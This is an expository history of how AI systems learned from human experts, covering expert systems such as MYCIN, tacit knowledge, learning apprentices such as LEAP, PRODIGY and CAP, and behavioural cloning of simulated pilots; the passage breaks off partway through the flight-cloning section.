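# Machines that learn from experts: a history from learning apprentices to human feedback training

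## What experts know and why machines found it hard to acquire

Since the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give machines the skills of human experts, such as diagnosing an infection, working out the structure of a molecule or flying an aircraft. The most direct way is to ask experts how they do it and program the answer. This worked well for some skills but badly for others, because the experts could not say how they did the job or gave an account that did not match what they did. Researchers developed other methods in response. Some copy a recorded performance, some infer the expert's goal, and some use the expert only as a judge. Current chatbots are trained with related methods, in which people write, compare and mark answers.

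### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is a program that answers questions in a narrow field by applying if-then rules, most of which come from interviews with a specialist. The standard example is MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the 1984 book by MYCIN's developers, reproduces a session in which a user types in a new rule. Under this rule, an organism is probably a *Bacteroides* if it is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that does not hold a standard laboratory stain), lives without oxygen, came from the patient's blood, and probably got there from the gut. The user enters a certainty of 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. The program then translates the rule into internal code and back into English, and prints the result for approval.

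In a consultation, MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion, finding the rules that could support it and checking their conditions. The physician's answers settled some conditions, and the program looked for further rules to settle the others. Because the rules were written in terms physicians used, the physician could ask why the program needed a fact, or how it had reached a conclusion, and read the chain of rules in reply.

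Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group began this line of work in 1965, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, far more than from the machinery that applies it. His evidence came largely from DENDRAL, the group's first such program, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. DENDRAL matched expert chemists only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied specialist knowledge. In one hard case, its rules about the mass spectrometer alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the group added readings from a second instrument and a simple theory for interpreting them, only the correct structure remained.

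If a program's performance depends mostly on its knowledge, acquiring that knowledge becomes the main difficulty. Feigenbaum called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building such programs, and the term stayed in use. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the difficulty and cost of getting an expert's knowledge into a program, and through the 1970s and 1980s researchers saw it as the main obstacle to expert systems.

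Part of the difficulty came from how the programs were written. The earliest version of DENDRAL had the atomic weight of carbon written into its code, so adding a new element meant rewriting the code. MYCIN's developers kept the medical rules separate from the program, and they report in *Knowledge Engineering* that this made acquiring knowledge easier, though less so than they had hoped. The remaining difficulty lay in the conversation between the expert and the knowledge engineer, who interviews the expert and writes the rules. The hardest stage was the first, when the two had to agree on the concepts they would use to describe the field. The engineer was a novice in medicine, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too coarse for solving hard cases.

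The expert and the engineer then worked in a loop. The expert proposed a rule, and the engineer entered it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. If something had, they discussed it and began again. If not, the expert tried new cases until one went wrong. MYCIN's developers had wrongly assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others and could ignore how the program combined rules. Experts had particular trouble with the certainty numbers. When asked how strongly a finding supported a diagnosis, some wanted to see similar rules first so that they could rank the new one against them.

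In favourable conditions, such interviews could produce a good deal. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung function tests, was the group's quickest success. Its engineers worked with a lung physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, using 100 carefully chosen cases, and produced 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert readings roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the test required. By Feigenbaum's account, all this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time. Gaps and contradictions in the emerging rules sometimes surprised the expert, which suggests that the physiologist had not been reciting a complete set of rules from memory.

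PUFF's task suited the method, however. The evidence consisted of measurements and entries in a patient record, and the answer was a type of disease and a degree of severity, for which doctors already had names. Agreement with experts is also a limited test, since it cannot expose a mistake that the experts and the rules share. This limit also applies to an early trial of MYCIN, outside the clinic, in which a panel of specialists reviewed the program's decisions. Feigenbaum reported that in 90 per cent of cases, most of the panel rated the program's decisions as the same as, or as good as, their own.

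Mark Stefik and Lynn Conway, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, spelled out the assumptions behind the interview method in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* (1982). The conventional approach, they wrote, assumes that the knowledge exists, that builders can find an expert who has it, and that the expert can put it into words with a knowledge engineer's help. They worked on computer chip design, where methods were still changing, and they asked how to proceed when those assumptions do not strictly hold. Sometimes there is no expert to interview. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter that traces the bottleneck to Feigenbaum, points out that people want robots and computers for many tasks in which no human has had the chance to become an expert.

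### Tacit knowledge

Before expert systems existed, Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had challenged the assumption that experts can put their knowledge into words. He opened *Tacit Knowing* (1962) with the remark that there are things we know but cannot tell. His everyday example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist can balance without knowing how they do it, or with a wrong idea of how. Tacit knowledge is what a person uses to do something well but cannot fully state.

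Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and merely relies on an awareness of its parts. A cyclist, for example, watches the road and relies on countless small movements of the arms and trunk. Paying attention to those movements spoils the riding, so skilled people are badly placed to observe their own skill in use. Researchers who film and analyse a person's movements may do better, and can pick out some of the parts. But Polanyi held that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every part still has to discover the knack of putting them together.

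Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words because the pupil does part of the work. The pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill the gaps in an instruction, and in doing so discovers something the teacher never said. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless to them until they have learned at the bedside what the symptoms look like in a patient. A rule-based expert system makes no such effort. It applies each rule exactly as written, so it lacks whatever a human pupil would have filled in.

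Feigenbaum partly agreed. He believed that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that this is why a doctorate or a medical internship takes the form of an apprenticeship. But he thought another person could patiently extract the knowledge by taking the expert through many specific problems. Polanyi accepted that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit, so the two disagreed about how much would remain tacit. PUFF is good evidence for Feigenbaum's view when the skill is reading test results. It has little bearing on physical skills, where people must decide too fast to reflect and rely on what they see and feel instead of numbers on a form.

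Interviews had a poor record of capturing those skills. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (1996), Claude Sammut, a computer scientist who worked on learning from recorded performance, gave the example of dockside cranes that carry heavy loads on a swinging rope. According to Sammut, some operators do much better than their colleagues and better than automatic controllers, but cannot explain how. They can usually name the goals and sub-goals they are working towards, so an interview may still be a good way to learn what to achieve next, though not how to move the lever.

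### Situations, actions, policies and rewards

Driving has the same division, and it is a familiar example for introducing the terms that later methods depend on. When a person steers a car along a road, the *situation*, which many papers call the state, is everything that matters for the next decision, such as the car's position in its lane, its direction, its speed and the bend ahead. The *action* is what the driver does in response, here the angle of the steering wheel. A *demonstration* is a record of the drive as a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them, recorded many times a minute.

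A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A crude one for steering fits on a line:

wheel angle to the left = 4 × *d* + *h*

Here *d* is the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and *h* is how many degrees it points to the right of the road's direction. A car half a metre too far right and pointing two degrees right gets a wheel angle of four degrees left. As the car returns to the centre and straightens up, both numbers shrink, and so does the correction.

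People can write some policies by hand. Sammut describes a policy for keeping a satellite steady, with a small table for each axis of rotation. The table for one axis has three rows for the angle and five columns for the speed of rotation, and each of its fifteen boxes holds an instruction to the thrusters. The boxes were easy to draw because the spacecraft's designers could say which angles were acceptable, and the policy worked in a detailed simulation. In other fields, people may have to supply an impossibly large number of rules to cover every situation.

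To move one lane to the left, a driver turns the wheel left, then turns it past the centre to the right to straighten the car, and then centres it. Almost every driver does this, but few could describe it. Xu and Wallis (2018), in *When flow is not enough*, cite earlier findings that drivers who get no visual feedback steer unevenly during a lane change and end up pointing the wrong way. In their own experiment, the unevenness persisted even when drivers saw a moving field like that produced by ordinary forward motion. This result needs careful interpretation, because drivers in a real car, who could also feel its motion, have changed lanes accurately without seeing the road. In either case, the skill depends on cues that drivers would be unlikely to mention if asked for the rule they follow.

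A *reward function* describes the task from the other end. It is a rule that scores situations or actions, and so defines what a learner should achieve. For the car it might be:

reward at each moment = −*d*² − *c* × (change in wheel angle)²

The first term penalises distance from the centre of the lane, the second penalises jerky steering, and the number *c* sets how much smoothness matters relative to accuracy. A drive's total score is the sum of its rewards. The formula doesn't specify the angle of the wheel, so the machine has to find a policy that scores well, for instance by trial and error in a simulator, which researchers call reinforcement learning. When *c* is near zero, the best policy stays close to the centre line but makes constant jerky corrections, and when *c* is large, it steers smoothly but drifts. Most passengers would want something in between, but no driver knows the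 right value of *c*, so a reward function can be as hard to get from an expert as a policy.

### What an expert can supply

An expert who cannot write down a policy or a reward function can still contribute in other ways. The table lists these contributions in rough historical order. The periods, which overlap, mark when each became a main line of research.

| What the expert supplies | In the case of a driver | Main period | Main method |
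|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rules | "Slow down before a bend" | 1965 to about 1990 | Expert systems |
| Single solved steps | One lane change, with a theory that explains why it works | 1980s and early 1990s | Learning apprentices, using explanation-based learning |
| Whole demonstrations | Recordings of complete drives | 1990 onward | Behavioural cloning; from 2000 also inverse reinforcement learning |
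| Judgments of others' work | "The second drive was better" | Late 2000s onward | Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) |
| Tests and rubrics | A check that the car stayed in its lane, or a list of marking criteria | Chiefly the 2020s | Reinforcement learning against verifiers and rubrics |

A learning apprentice is an interactive assistant that learns from its users' ordinary work. LEAP, a 1985 learning apprentice for circuit designers, learned from single design steps. Explanation-based learning generalises from one example by proving why it works and keeping only the features used in the proof. The proof needs a domain theory, a stored body of facts and rules about the field. The old bottleneck remains because somebody still has to write that theory.

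Behavioural cloning learns a policy without a theory, by predicting the expert's recorded action from the situation. Sammut credits its first demonstration to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie, who applied it to pole balancing in 1990. Sammut sums up the idea as asking people to show a skill instead of explaining it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of recording but looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

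An expert who provides judgments does not need to perform the task. A passenger who has never learned to drive, for example, can tell a smooth ride from a rough one. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict such judgments and then train the system to score well on it. A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer or design is correct, and a rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. Both require an expert to state in advance what matters, as in the 1970s, but the expert now describes the result rather than the method.

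These methods differ in whether the expert must be right and whether the expert must be able to explain. An expert can easily meet one requirement without the other. Imagine a driver who cuts corners but sincerely believes that they keep to the middle of the lane. An interviewer would record a false account of how this driver drives, but the account would be a sound rule for driving. A program that copied recordings of the driver would learn to cut corners. A program that looked for the driver's goal might conclude that the driver wanted to save time, and might then cut corners more sharply than the driver did. When judging other people's driving, the same person might well mark them down for cutting corners. A lane sensor would detect the fault every time, provided that whoever wrote the test had thought of corners. We can therefore compare the methods by asking what happens when the expert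 is wrong or cannot explain, and whether anyone would notice.

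## Learning apprentices that learned from their users' work

A learning apprentice is a program that works out an explanation of the expert's work itself, instead of relying on the expert to explain it. The user does a piece of ordinary work, such as designing part of a circuit, and the program tries to prove that the result is right. If it succeeds, it stores a general version of the step and can suggest it next time. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg of Rutgers University proposed such assistants in *LEAP* (1985) as a way round the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

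### Generalising from one example

Most learning programs of the time compared many examples and looked for what they had in common. A program that learned about cups this way would need a large collection of cups and other objects, and it could still settle on a coincidence, such as all the cups being red. Explanation-based learning needs only one cup, because it starts with a theory of what makes something a cup. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, showed that several earlier programs did versions of the same thing, and set out a common procedure with four inputs. They illustrated it with cups, an example they took from Patrick Winston and colleagues:

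- The *goal concept* defines what the program should learn to recognise. A cup is an open vessel that is stable and that a person can lift.
- The *training example* describes one particular cup. It belongs to Edgar, has a certain colour, is light, and has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that faces upwards.
- The *domain theory* has three rules. A light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with an upward-facing hollow is an open vessel.
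- The *operationality criterion* restricts the terms in which the program may express its answer. The purpose here is to recognise cups by sight, so the answer may mention only physical features.

The program first builds a proof that the example fits the definition. Edgar's cup is light and has a handle, so it is liftable. Its flat bottom makes it stable, and its upward-facing hollow makes it an open vessel. The program then works back through the proof, looking for conditions under which every step would still hold, and joins them into a rule. An object is a cup if it is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-facing hollow. The rule leaves out the owner and the colour because the proof never used them.

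For the cup, working back through the proof does little more than replace "this object" with "any object". Another example in the same paper needs more. A box sits on an end table, and the program has to learn when it is safe to stack one thing on another. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. The theory assumes that an end table weighs 5. The box is therefore lighter than the table, which the theory counts as safe. If the program merely replaced the names of the two objects, it would get a rule about things with a volume of exactly 1 and a density of exactly 0.1. Working backwards gives the condition that the proof depends on:

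volume of *x* × density of *x* < 5, and *y* is an end table

A program that compared examples would have trouble finding this condition, which compares the product of two measurements with a constant. It would normally try simple features before complicated ones, so it would first have to consider many irrelevant facts, such as the colours of the objects or the sex of their owners.

The rule is narrower than the definition it came from. The definition also allows stacking on anything that isn't fragile, but this proof relied on weight, so the rule covers only weight, and only end tables. The rule also follows entirely from the theory the program already had, so learning it only lets the program reach the same conclusions faster. Mitchell and colleagues point out that without the restriction on terms, the original definition would be an acceptable answer and the program would have nothing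 to learn.

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, a reply in the next issue of the same journal, used the electric light to explain what the expert still contributes. Someone who knew enough physics could in principle work out how to turn electricity into light, but they would face the kind of search that Edison faced and might arrive at the neon tube instead. Someone who sees a working bulb, or gets the hint to try tungsten, has a far easier task, because following another person's solution takes less search than finding one. In the same way, an expert's work directs the program to a conclusion worth proving. DeJong and Mooney thought this especially promising for expert systems, because the builders never ask the expert to put a method into words.

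### What a proof can miss

DeJong and Mooney raised six objections to the common procedure. Several concern cases where the program has a valid proof but still learns a poor rule.

One of their examples is a cup with a suitcase handle, which looks like a small pail. Winston's program, the source of the cup example, had no general rules about handles and bottoms. It reasoned by analogy with stored cases, and concluded that a handle makes a cup liftable because it makes a suitcase liftable. By that reasoning the pail is a good cup, but it is hard to drink from because the hand holding it is in the way. Adding "a person can drink from it" to the definition does not solve the problem if the program checks each requirement separately, because the two requirements interact. The pail would pass both checks, since it is liftable and an open vessel of that shape is normally fine to drink from.

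A program could check every possible interaction, but DeJong and Mooney thought this would take far too long for an object as complicated as a cup. They suggested keeping the simple theory and repairing rules after they fail. When someone cannot drink from the pail, the program goes back to its proof, finds the step that put the hand there, and narrows the rule. They preferred the name explanation-based learning to explanation-based generalisation partly because the program also has to learn when a rule is too general.

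Rules can also be too narrow. DeJong and Mooney's own program read a story in which a man kidnaps a millionaire's daughter, telephones the father and collects a ransom. The telephone call belongs in the proof because the father pays only if he knows the terms. The 1986 procedure would learn that kidnappers must use a telephone, although a letter would work too. DeJong and Mooney's remedy was to use general patterns the program already had. If it recognises the story as a capture followed by a bargain, it can keep those two patterns and drop the details of how this kidnapper carried them out.

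A third example concerns the reliability of experts. A robot watches someone assemble a miniature bench. The demonstrator lifts one piece straight up, slides it across, rotates it and lowers it into place. The robot could replace the first three movements with a single faster one, but the procedure keeps them all because each contributes to the proof that the bench ends up correctly assembled. The proof keeps the program from learning an assembly that does not work, but not from copying the demonstrator's wasted effort. DeJong and Mooney proposed that the program replace observed actions with better ones whenever its theory already contained them, though this helps only with faults that the theory can recognise.

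They also criticised the restriction on terms. Mitchell and colleagues allowed a learned rule to use any term that was easy to check, but how easy a term is to check can depend on the case. "Provable" is easy to check for 2 + 2 = 4 but was very hard to check for Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had proved in 1986. Similarly, the volume of an irregular object may be harder to find than the volume of a box. A rule learned from an example where its terms were easy to check could therefore be slow to use on later examples.

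Another, more technical objection was that the 1986 procedure could produce rules that were too general. Given a suicide as an example of one person killing another, it finds conditions that are right for suicide but attaches them to a rule about killing anybody. The LEAP project had already avoided this mistake. As DeJong and Mooney acknowledge, Mitchell and colleagues had described in 1985 how to rebuild the proof from the general conditions and read off the narrower conclusion.

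### How LEAP learned from a circuit designer

LEAP worked with VEXED, a design aid for digital circuits. A designer starts with a box and a description of what it must do, then divides it into smaller boxes until each one is a standard part. At each step, VEXED uses its stored rules to suggest ways to divide the box. The designer can choose a suggestion or reject them all and draw something else. When the designer rejects them all, LEAP can learn from the problem (what the box must do) and the solution (what the designer drew).

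Digital circuits use signals that are either 1 or 0, and small components called gates combine them. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. A NOR gate does the reverse of an OR gate, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. In LEAP's main example, the box has to compute:

(*a* OR *b*) AND (*c* OR *d*)

The program suggests the obvious circuit, with two OR gates that feed an AND gate. The user rejects it and draws three NOR gates. One takes *a* and *b*, another takes *c* and *d*, and their outputs go into the third. A designer might well prefer this, since in the chip technology of the time a NOR gate needed fewer transistors than an OR gate or an AND gate. But LEAP doesn't ask for a reason. It works out what the drawn circuit computes and tries to show that this matches the description:

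1. The circuit computes NOT (NOT (*a* OR *b*) OR NOT (*c* OR *d*)).
2. By a standard law of logic, NOT (*p* OR *q*) is the same as (NOT *p*) AND (NOT *q*). The circuit therefore computes NOT NOT (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT NOT (*c* OR *d*).
3. Two NOTs cancel, which leaves (*a* OR *b*) AND (*c* OR *d*).

LEAP then traces the conditions of the proof back through the circuit to its inputs. The proof requires four signals, each 1 or 0, combined in this pattern. It doesn't depend on where the signals come from or what the rest of the chip does, so LEAP leaves these details out. The stored rule covers any box that must compute an AND of two ORs, even if *a* is itself the result of a long calculation. LEAP has learned a design step from one drawing and can suggest it to other users in other circuits.

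The proof also protects LEAP from its users' mistakes, as long as LEAP's theory is correct. Suppose the designer had drawn an OR gate at the end instead of the third NOR gate. The circuit would then always output the opposite of the correct value, so the proof would fail and LEAP would store nothing. A program that only recorded what designers drew would have added the faulty circuit to its suggestions.

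Mitchell and colleagues recognised that the theory could be wrong too. A theory of logic treats wires and gates as ideal, but real ones have parasitic capacitance, which means they store small amounts of unintended charge. This can slow a signal enough to make the circuit fail. A theory that ignores the effect can let a faulty circuit pass the check. LEAP would then generalise the mistake and suggest it wherever the pattern appeared. The error might also be harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, because the rule comes with a proof.

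### Correct designs and preferred designs

The designer in the example knew that three NOR gates would do the job and that, in this case, they were better than the alternative. LEAP could prove only that they would do the job. To prove that they were better, it would have needed a theory of cost, speed and size, and a way to weigh them against one another. It would also have had to compare the circuit with other possible ones, which a proof of correctness does not require.

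Mitchell and colleagues therefore kept correct designs apart from preferred ones. One set of rules contained designs that would work, and separate control knowledge helped to choose among them. In terms of a driver's policy, the first set gives the actions allowed in a situation but not which one to take. This separation limited the harm one designer's taste could do. If a designer chose NOR gates out of habit, LEAP would still correctly learn that NOR gates work, without having to conclude that everyone should use them.

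The designer's preference was still worth learning, since much of an expert's skill lies in choosing well among options that would all work. A later version of LEAP, described in *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (Mahadevan and colleagues, 1993), also learned rules for ranking alternative designs and extended an incomplete theory of what circuits cost. It extended the theory using determinations, which are statements that certain facts determine another fact, without specifying its value. For example, someone might know that a used car's make, model and age largely determine its price, without knowing a formula for it. A program could then use a single sale to estimate the price of other cars of the same make, model and age.

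In an experimental study, LEAP learned a significant subset of a hand-written knowledge base for designing logic circuits. This is good evidence that an apprentice can learn useful rules from normal work, though the study also found limitations. The result is weaker evidence about skills that experts cannot describe, because the researchers compared LEAP with knowledge that someone had already written down.

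### Fields without a domain theory

Circuit design suited LEAP unusually well because logicians had worked out the necessary algebra in the nineteenth century, and a computer can apply it without human judgment. Most experts work in fields that have no comparable formal rules.

Medical diagnosis is an important example because MYCIN was built for it. No theory of the body is complete enough for a program to prove that a patient with certain findings has a particular disease. A diagnosis otherwise looks like the kind of solved step that an apprentice could learn from, with the findings as the problem and the disease as the solution. MYCIN's own rules could not supply the missing theory, because they recorded how strongly a specialist thought a finding supported a conclusion, and a chain of such opinions does not prove a diagnosis. Using the rules to check an apprentice's users would mainly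 test whether one doctor agreed with another.

In other fields a theory exists but the program cannot use it. The rules of chess are enough to prove that a move is best, but the proof would usually be far too long for a computer to find. A theory can also contradict itself. Mitchell and colleagues listed incomplete, intractable and inconsistent theories among the open problems for explanation-based learning, and DeJong and Mooney's pail example suggests that even the theory of cups has one of these problems.

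A learning apprentice requires someone to write a theory instead of rules for doing the job. This can be very worthwhile in circuit design, because a few laws of logic are enough to check an enormous number of circuits, and the person who writes them down does not need to be a good designer. It is a poor choice in medicine, because writing the theory would be harder than interviewing the doctor.

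### The utility problem

Even with a perfect theory, a program can learn correct rules that make it worse at its job, because every rule takes time to check, whether or not it applies. Mitchell and colleagues mentioned this danger in a footnote in 1986. One of their examples was a program that learned when to use particular steps in solving integrals, such as moving the 7 outside the integral of 7*x*². A rule to use a step if it leaves a solvable integral would be correct, but the program might have to solve the integral to check it.

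Steven Minton and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the problem in PRODIGY, a general program for planning a series of actions. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Explanation Based Learning*, called PRODIGY a learning apprentice, and warned that rules learned from explanations could take a lot of computing to use. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (1987), they stated the requirement that a rule's total benefit must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. University lecture notes titled *Explanation-Based Learning* give Minton's measure as a formula:

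utility = (average time saved × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, but applies in only one of every 50 checks. It saves an average of 4 milliseconds per check. If each check takes 10 milliseconds, the rule slows the program by an average of 6 milliseconds per check. Researchers called this the utility problem, and it gets worse as a program accumulates rules that are only occasionally useful.

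PRODIGY learned rules to guide its own search. At each point it had to choose which line of search to continue, which goal to pursue, which action to try and which objects to use. The learned rules selected, rejected or preferred particular choices. PRODIGY limited the number of examples it analysed, simplified the resulting rules, and then monitored their performance, discarding any that seemed to take more computation than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991) reports in *Book Review*, an assessment of Minton's book on the system, that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated.

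With the remaining rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast as before, close to its speed with rules written by people. Minton tested it on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Most of the useful rules came from choices that had failed or goals that had interfered with one another, and few came from successes. If this held more widely, an apprentice that saw only its users' finished work would miss some of the best examples to learn from. But Zito-Wolf cautioned that PRODIGY selected examples of success more restrictively than other examples, so the comparison may not have been fair.

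Zito-Wolf also thought the improvement should have grown with the size of the problem. If a planner has three options at each of 10 steps, it may have to consider 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, sequences. If good rules remove one option at every step, only 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, remain, a nearly 60-fold reduction. With 20 steps, the reduction would be more than 3,000-fold. Minton's results did not clearly show this pattern. Because PRODIGY learned overly specific rules from complicated examples, the results also depended on training problems that started easy and gradually became harder, whereas an apprentice has to take its users' work in whatever order it arrives.

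Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, reported that PRODIGY, despite its filter, could learn rules that made the planner up to ten times slower than it was without learning. They identified two shortcuts that could cause this. PRODIGY estimated how much time a rule would save from a single example, and it judged each rule without considering the others. If two rules both rule out the same dead end, for example, PRODIGY may credit each with the whole saving, although the planner needs only one of them.

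Gratch and DeJong's program, COMPOSER, used statistics to decide whether to adopt a proposed rule. It recorded what the rule would have saved on each training problem, without letting the rule affect the search, and adopted it only when the evidence of a benefit reached a set level of confidence, 90 per cent in their tests. It then collected new evidence on the other candidates, since their value might have changed. In three planning domains, with 100 training problems each, COMPOSER did better than all the rival methods Gratch and DeJong tried. In one of those domains it did so by adopting no rules, which left the planner unchanged. A method with stricter statistical guarantees adopted nothing within 100 examples in any domain, and Gratch and DeJong found that running it until it had finished learning would take too much computation.

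Researchers disagreed somewhat about when learning of this kind would be worthwhile. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, argued that PRODIGY did well when its explanations were not recursive. A recursive explanation relies on a smaller case of what it explains. For example, a robot can clear a block by removing the block on top, but it must first clear that upper block. Etzioni's theory predicted how PRODIGY would perform on a wide range of problems. Gratch and DeJong tested a rule that adopted everything learned from non-recursive explanations, and their results made them doubt that the rule was reliable.

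Later work removed part of the problem. In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom separated two difficulties, having many rules and having individual rules that are slow to check. On the number of rules, they cite work by Robert Doorenbos in which a program learned more than a million rules while the computation needed to check them grew more slowly than their number. On slow rules, they found that the learning procedure was partly at fault because it discarded information that had made the original solution efficient, such as which options the program had tried first. When they changed the procedure to keep this information, they could prove that using a learned rule would never take more computation than the problem solving it replaced. The utility problem was therefore not a permanent obstacle to explanation-based learning. The need for a complete and correct theory was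 more serious, and faster checking did not remove it.

### CAP and the turn to statistics

By the early 1990s, Mitchell had moved to Carnegie Mellon and was working on arranging meetings, a task for which nobody had a theory. He and four colleagues described CAP (Calendar Apprentice), which helped people at the university with this task, in *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994). Like LEAP, CAP had no separate training mode. As a user entered a meeting, it suggested details such as the length and location. The user could accept the suggestion or type something else, and the final entry became a training example.

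How long a meeting with a student should last depends on the people, the time of year and what they are used to, so no one can prove that an hour is right. CAP therefore looked for regularities in what its users had done. Each night it built new decision trees from the latest 180 meetings. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. In a tree for the length of a meeting, the first question might be whether there is only one other person, and the second whether that person is a student. If both answers are yes, the prediction might be an hour. CAP turned the branches of its trees into rules that users could read.

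CAP returned to comparing many examples, the approach that explanation-based learning had tried to improve on. LEAP could learn a permanent rule from one circuit, but CAP needed many meetings and had to keep relearning. Its accuracy fell between semesters, when people's timetables changed but most of the 180 meetings in its record still came from the old semester. A shorter record would have let CAP adjust faster but left less evidence for each rule.

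Some rules learned this way may be more reliable than others. An assistant that could tell which rules were reliable could reasonably use them to fill in answers and leave the other decisions to the user. CAP could estimate a rule's reliability by checking it against later meetings. This gave it some protection against coincidences in its training data, though much less than a proof would have.

CAP also had no independent way to find its users' mistakes. When a designer drew a faulty circuit, LEAP could compare it with the description of what the circuit had to do, but CAP had only the calendar. If someone regularly booked a room that was too small, CAP would learn to suggest that room, and its measured accuracy would rise when the person accepted. LEAP had kept correct designs separate from preferred ones because it could check only whether a design was correct. CAP could learn only its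 users' preferences, and their choices served as both its training examples and the standard for measuring its accuracy.

CAP's suggestions also influenced the choices it learned from, since users saw them before deciding and might have chosen differently with other advice. Someone who doesn't mind whether a meeting lasts 30 minutes or an hour may accept whichever CAP suggests. The calendar then records a preference the person never had, and CAP uses it as evidence when building the next night's decision tree. This also makes it hard to compare two sets of rules on the same calendar. The set whose suggestions users saw may look better than it is because some users simply went along with them, while the other set is marked wrong for suggestions the same users might have accepted just as readily.

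## Behavioural cloning, or copying an expert's recorded actions

CAP compared its users' past calendar entries to learn to predict what they would enter. Behavioural cloning learns physical skills such as flying and driving in much the same way, from recordings of an expert's actions.

Driving differs from managing a calendar mainly because each action changes the next situation. If CAP suggests the wrong length for a meeting, the user corrects it and the next meeting is barely affected. But a program that steers slightly too far left next gets a view of the road that the expert may never have faced. Much of the research on cloning deals with this problem.

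### From pole balancing to cloning

The earliest experiments used a balancing task. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Ivan Bratko, in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997), describes a typical version with a one-kilogram cart and a one-metre pole, in which the controller chooses only the direction of a push of fixed strength. Four numbers describe the situation: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. Control engineers have a one-line solution, which is to push in the direction given by the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers. The task is a convenient test of copying because failure is obvious and researchers already know what a good policy looks like.

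In 1960, P. E. K. Donaldson published a technique for matching a machine's output to a person's while the person balanced a pole. In 1964, Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith trained Adaline, an early artificial neuron, to balance the pole. Adaline computes a weighted sum of its inputs and gives one of two outputs depending on the sum's sign, so its form resembles the engineers' solution. During training, it compares its output with the teacher's action and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Widrow returned to the machine in a 1987 paper, "The Original Adaptive Neural Net Broom-Balancer". In 1969, R. A. Chambers and Donald Michie had a person and a learning program cooperate on the same task.

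Michie's group returned to pole balancing in 1990, this time using programs that turned recordings into readable rules. According to Bratko, Michie coined the phrase "behavioural cloning" in 1993. Sammut credits Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie with the first demonstration. That is true of the later, rule-based form of the method, but the idea of training a machine on a person's actions was by then 30 years old. The group valued the rules as a way round the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because an operator who could not state the rules of a skill might still be able to read them in a clone.

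### Learning to fly

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie applied the method to a much harder task, flying a simulated aircraft from take-off to landing. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times:

1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Stay level until the runway is 32,000 feet behind.
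3. Turn right to a compass heading of about 330 degrees.
4. At about 42,000 feet north, turn left to head back towards the runway.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend, keeping in line.
7. Land.

The simulator wrote a record whenever a pilot changed a control. A flight produced up to 1,000 records, so the 90 flights gave about 90,000. Each record listed the aircraft's position, speed, angles, rates of turn, fuel and control settings. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to a sudden event, so the researchers paired each action with the situation a short time earlier. This was a compromise, because they could not know what the pilot had responded to, and pilots often act on where they expect the aircraft to be.

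The researchers modelled each pilot separately using C4.5, a program that builds decision trees like CAP's. For each stage of the flight, C4.5 built one tree for each of four controls: the elevators (which tilt the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the wings), the thrust and the flaps. This made 28 trees per pilot. C4.5 could predict only labels, so they first divided each control's settings into ranges. They also removed the intermediate readings that the simulator had recorded as the stick moved between positions. They then cut back each tree until the autopilot could no longer fly with it, and kept the smallest version that worked.

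The elevator tree for take-off, from one pilot's data, amounts to this:

- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, keep the stick level.
- If it is lower and the aircraft is moving, pull back hard.
- If it is lower and the aircraft is standing still, keep the stick level.

The 4 degrees in the rule is lower than the angle the pilot was aiming for. The autopilot waited before carrying out each instruction, to imitate a human reaction time, and the nose kept rising during the delay. It usually reached about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's own value. A reader who took the rule as flying advice would therefore aim for the wrong angle.

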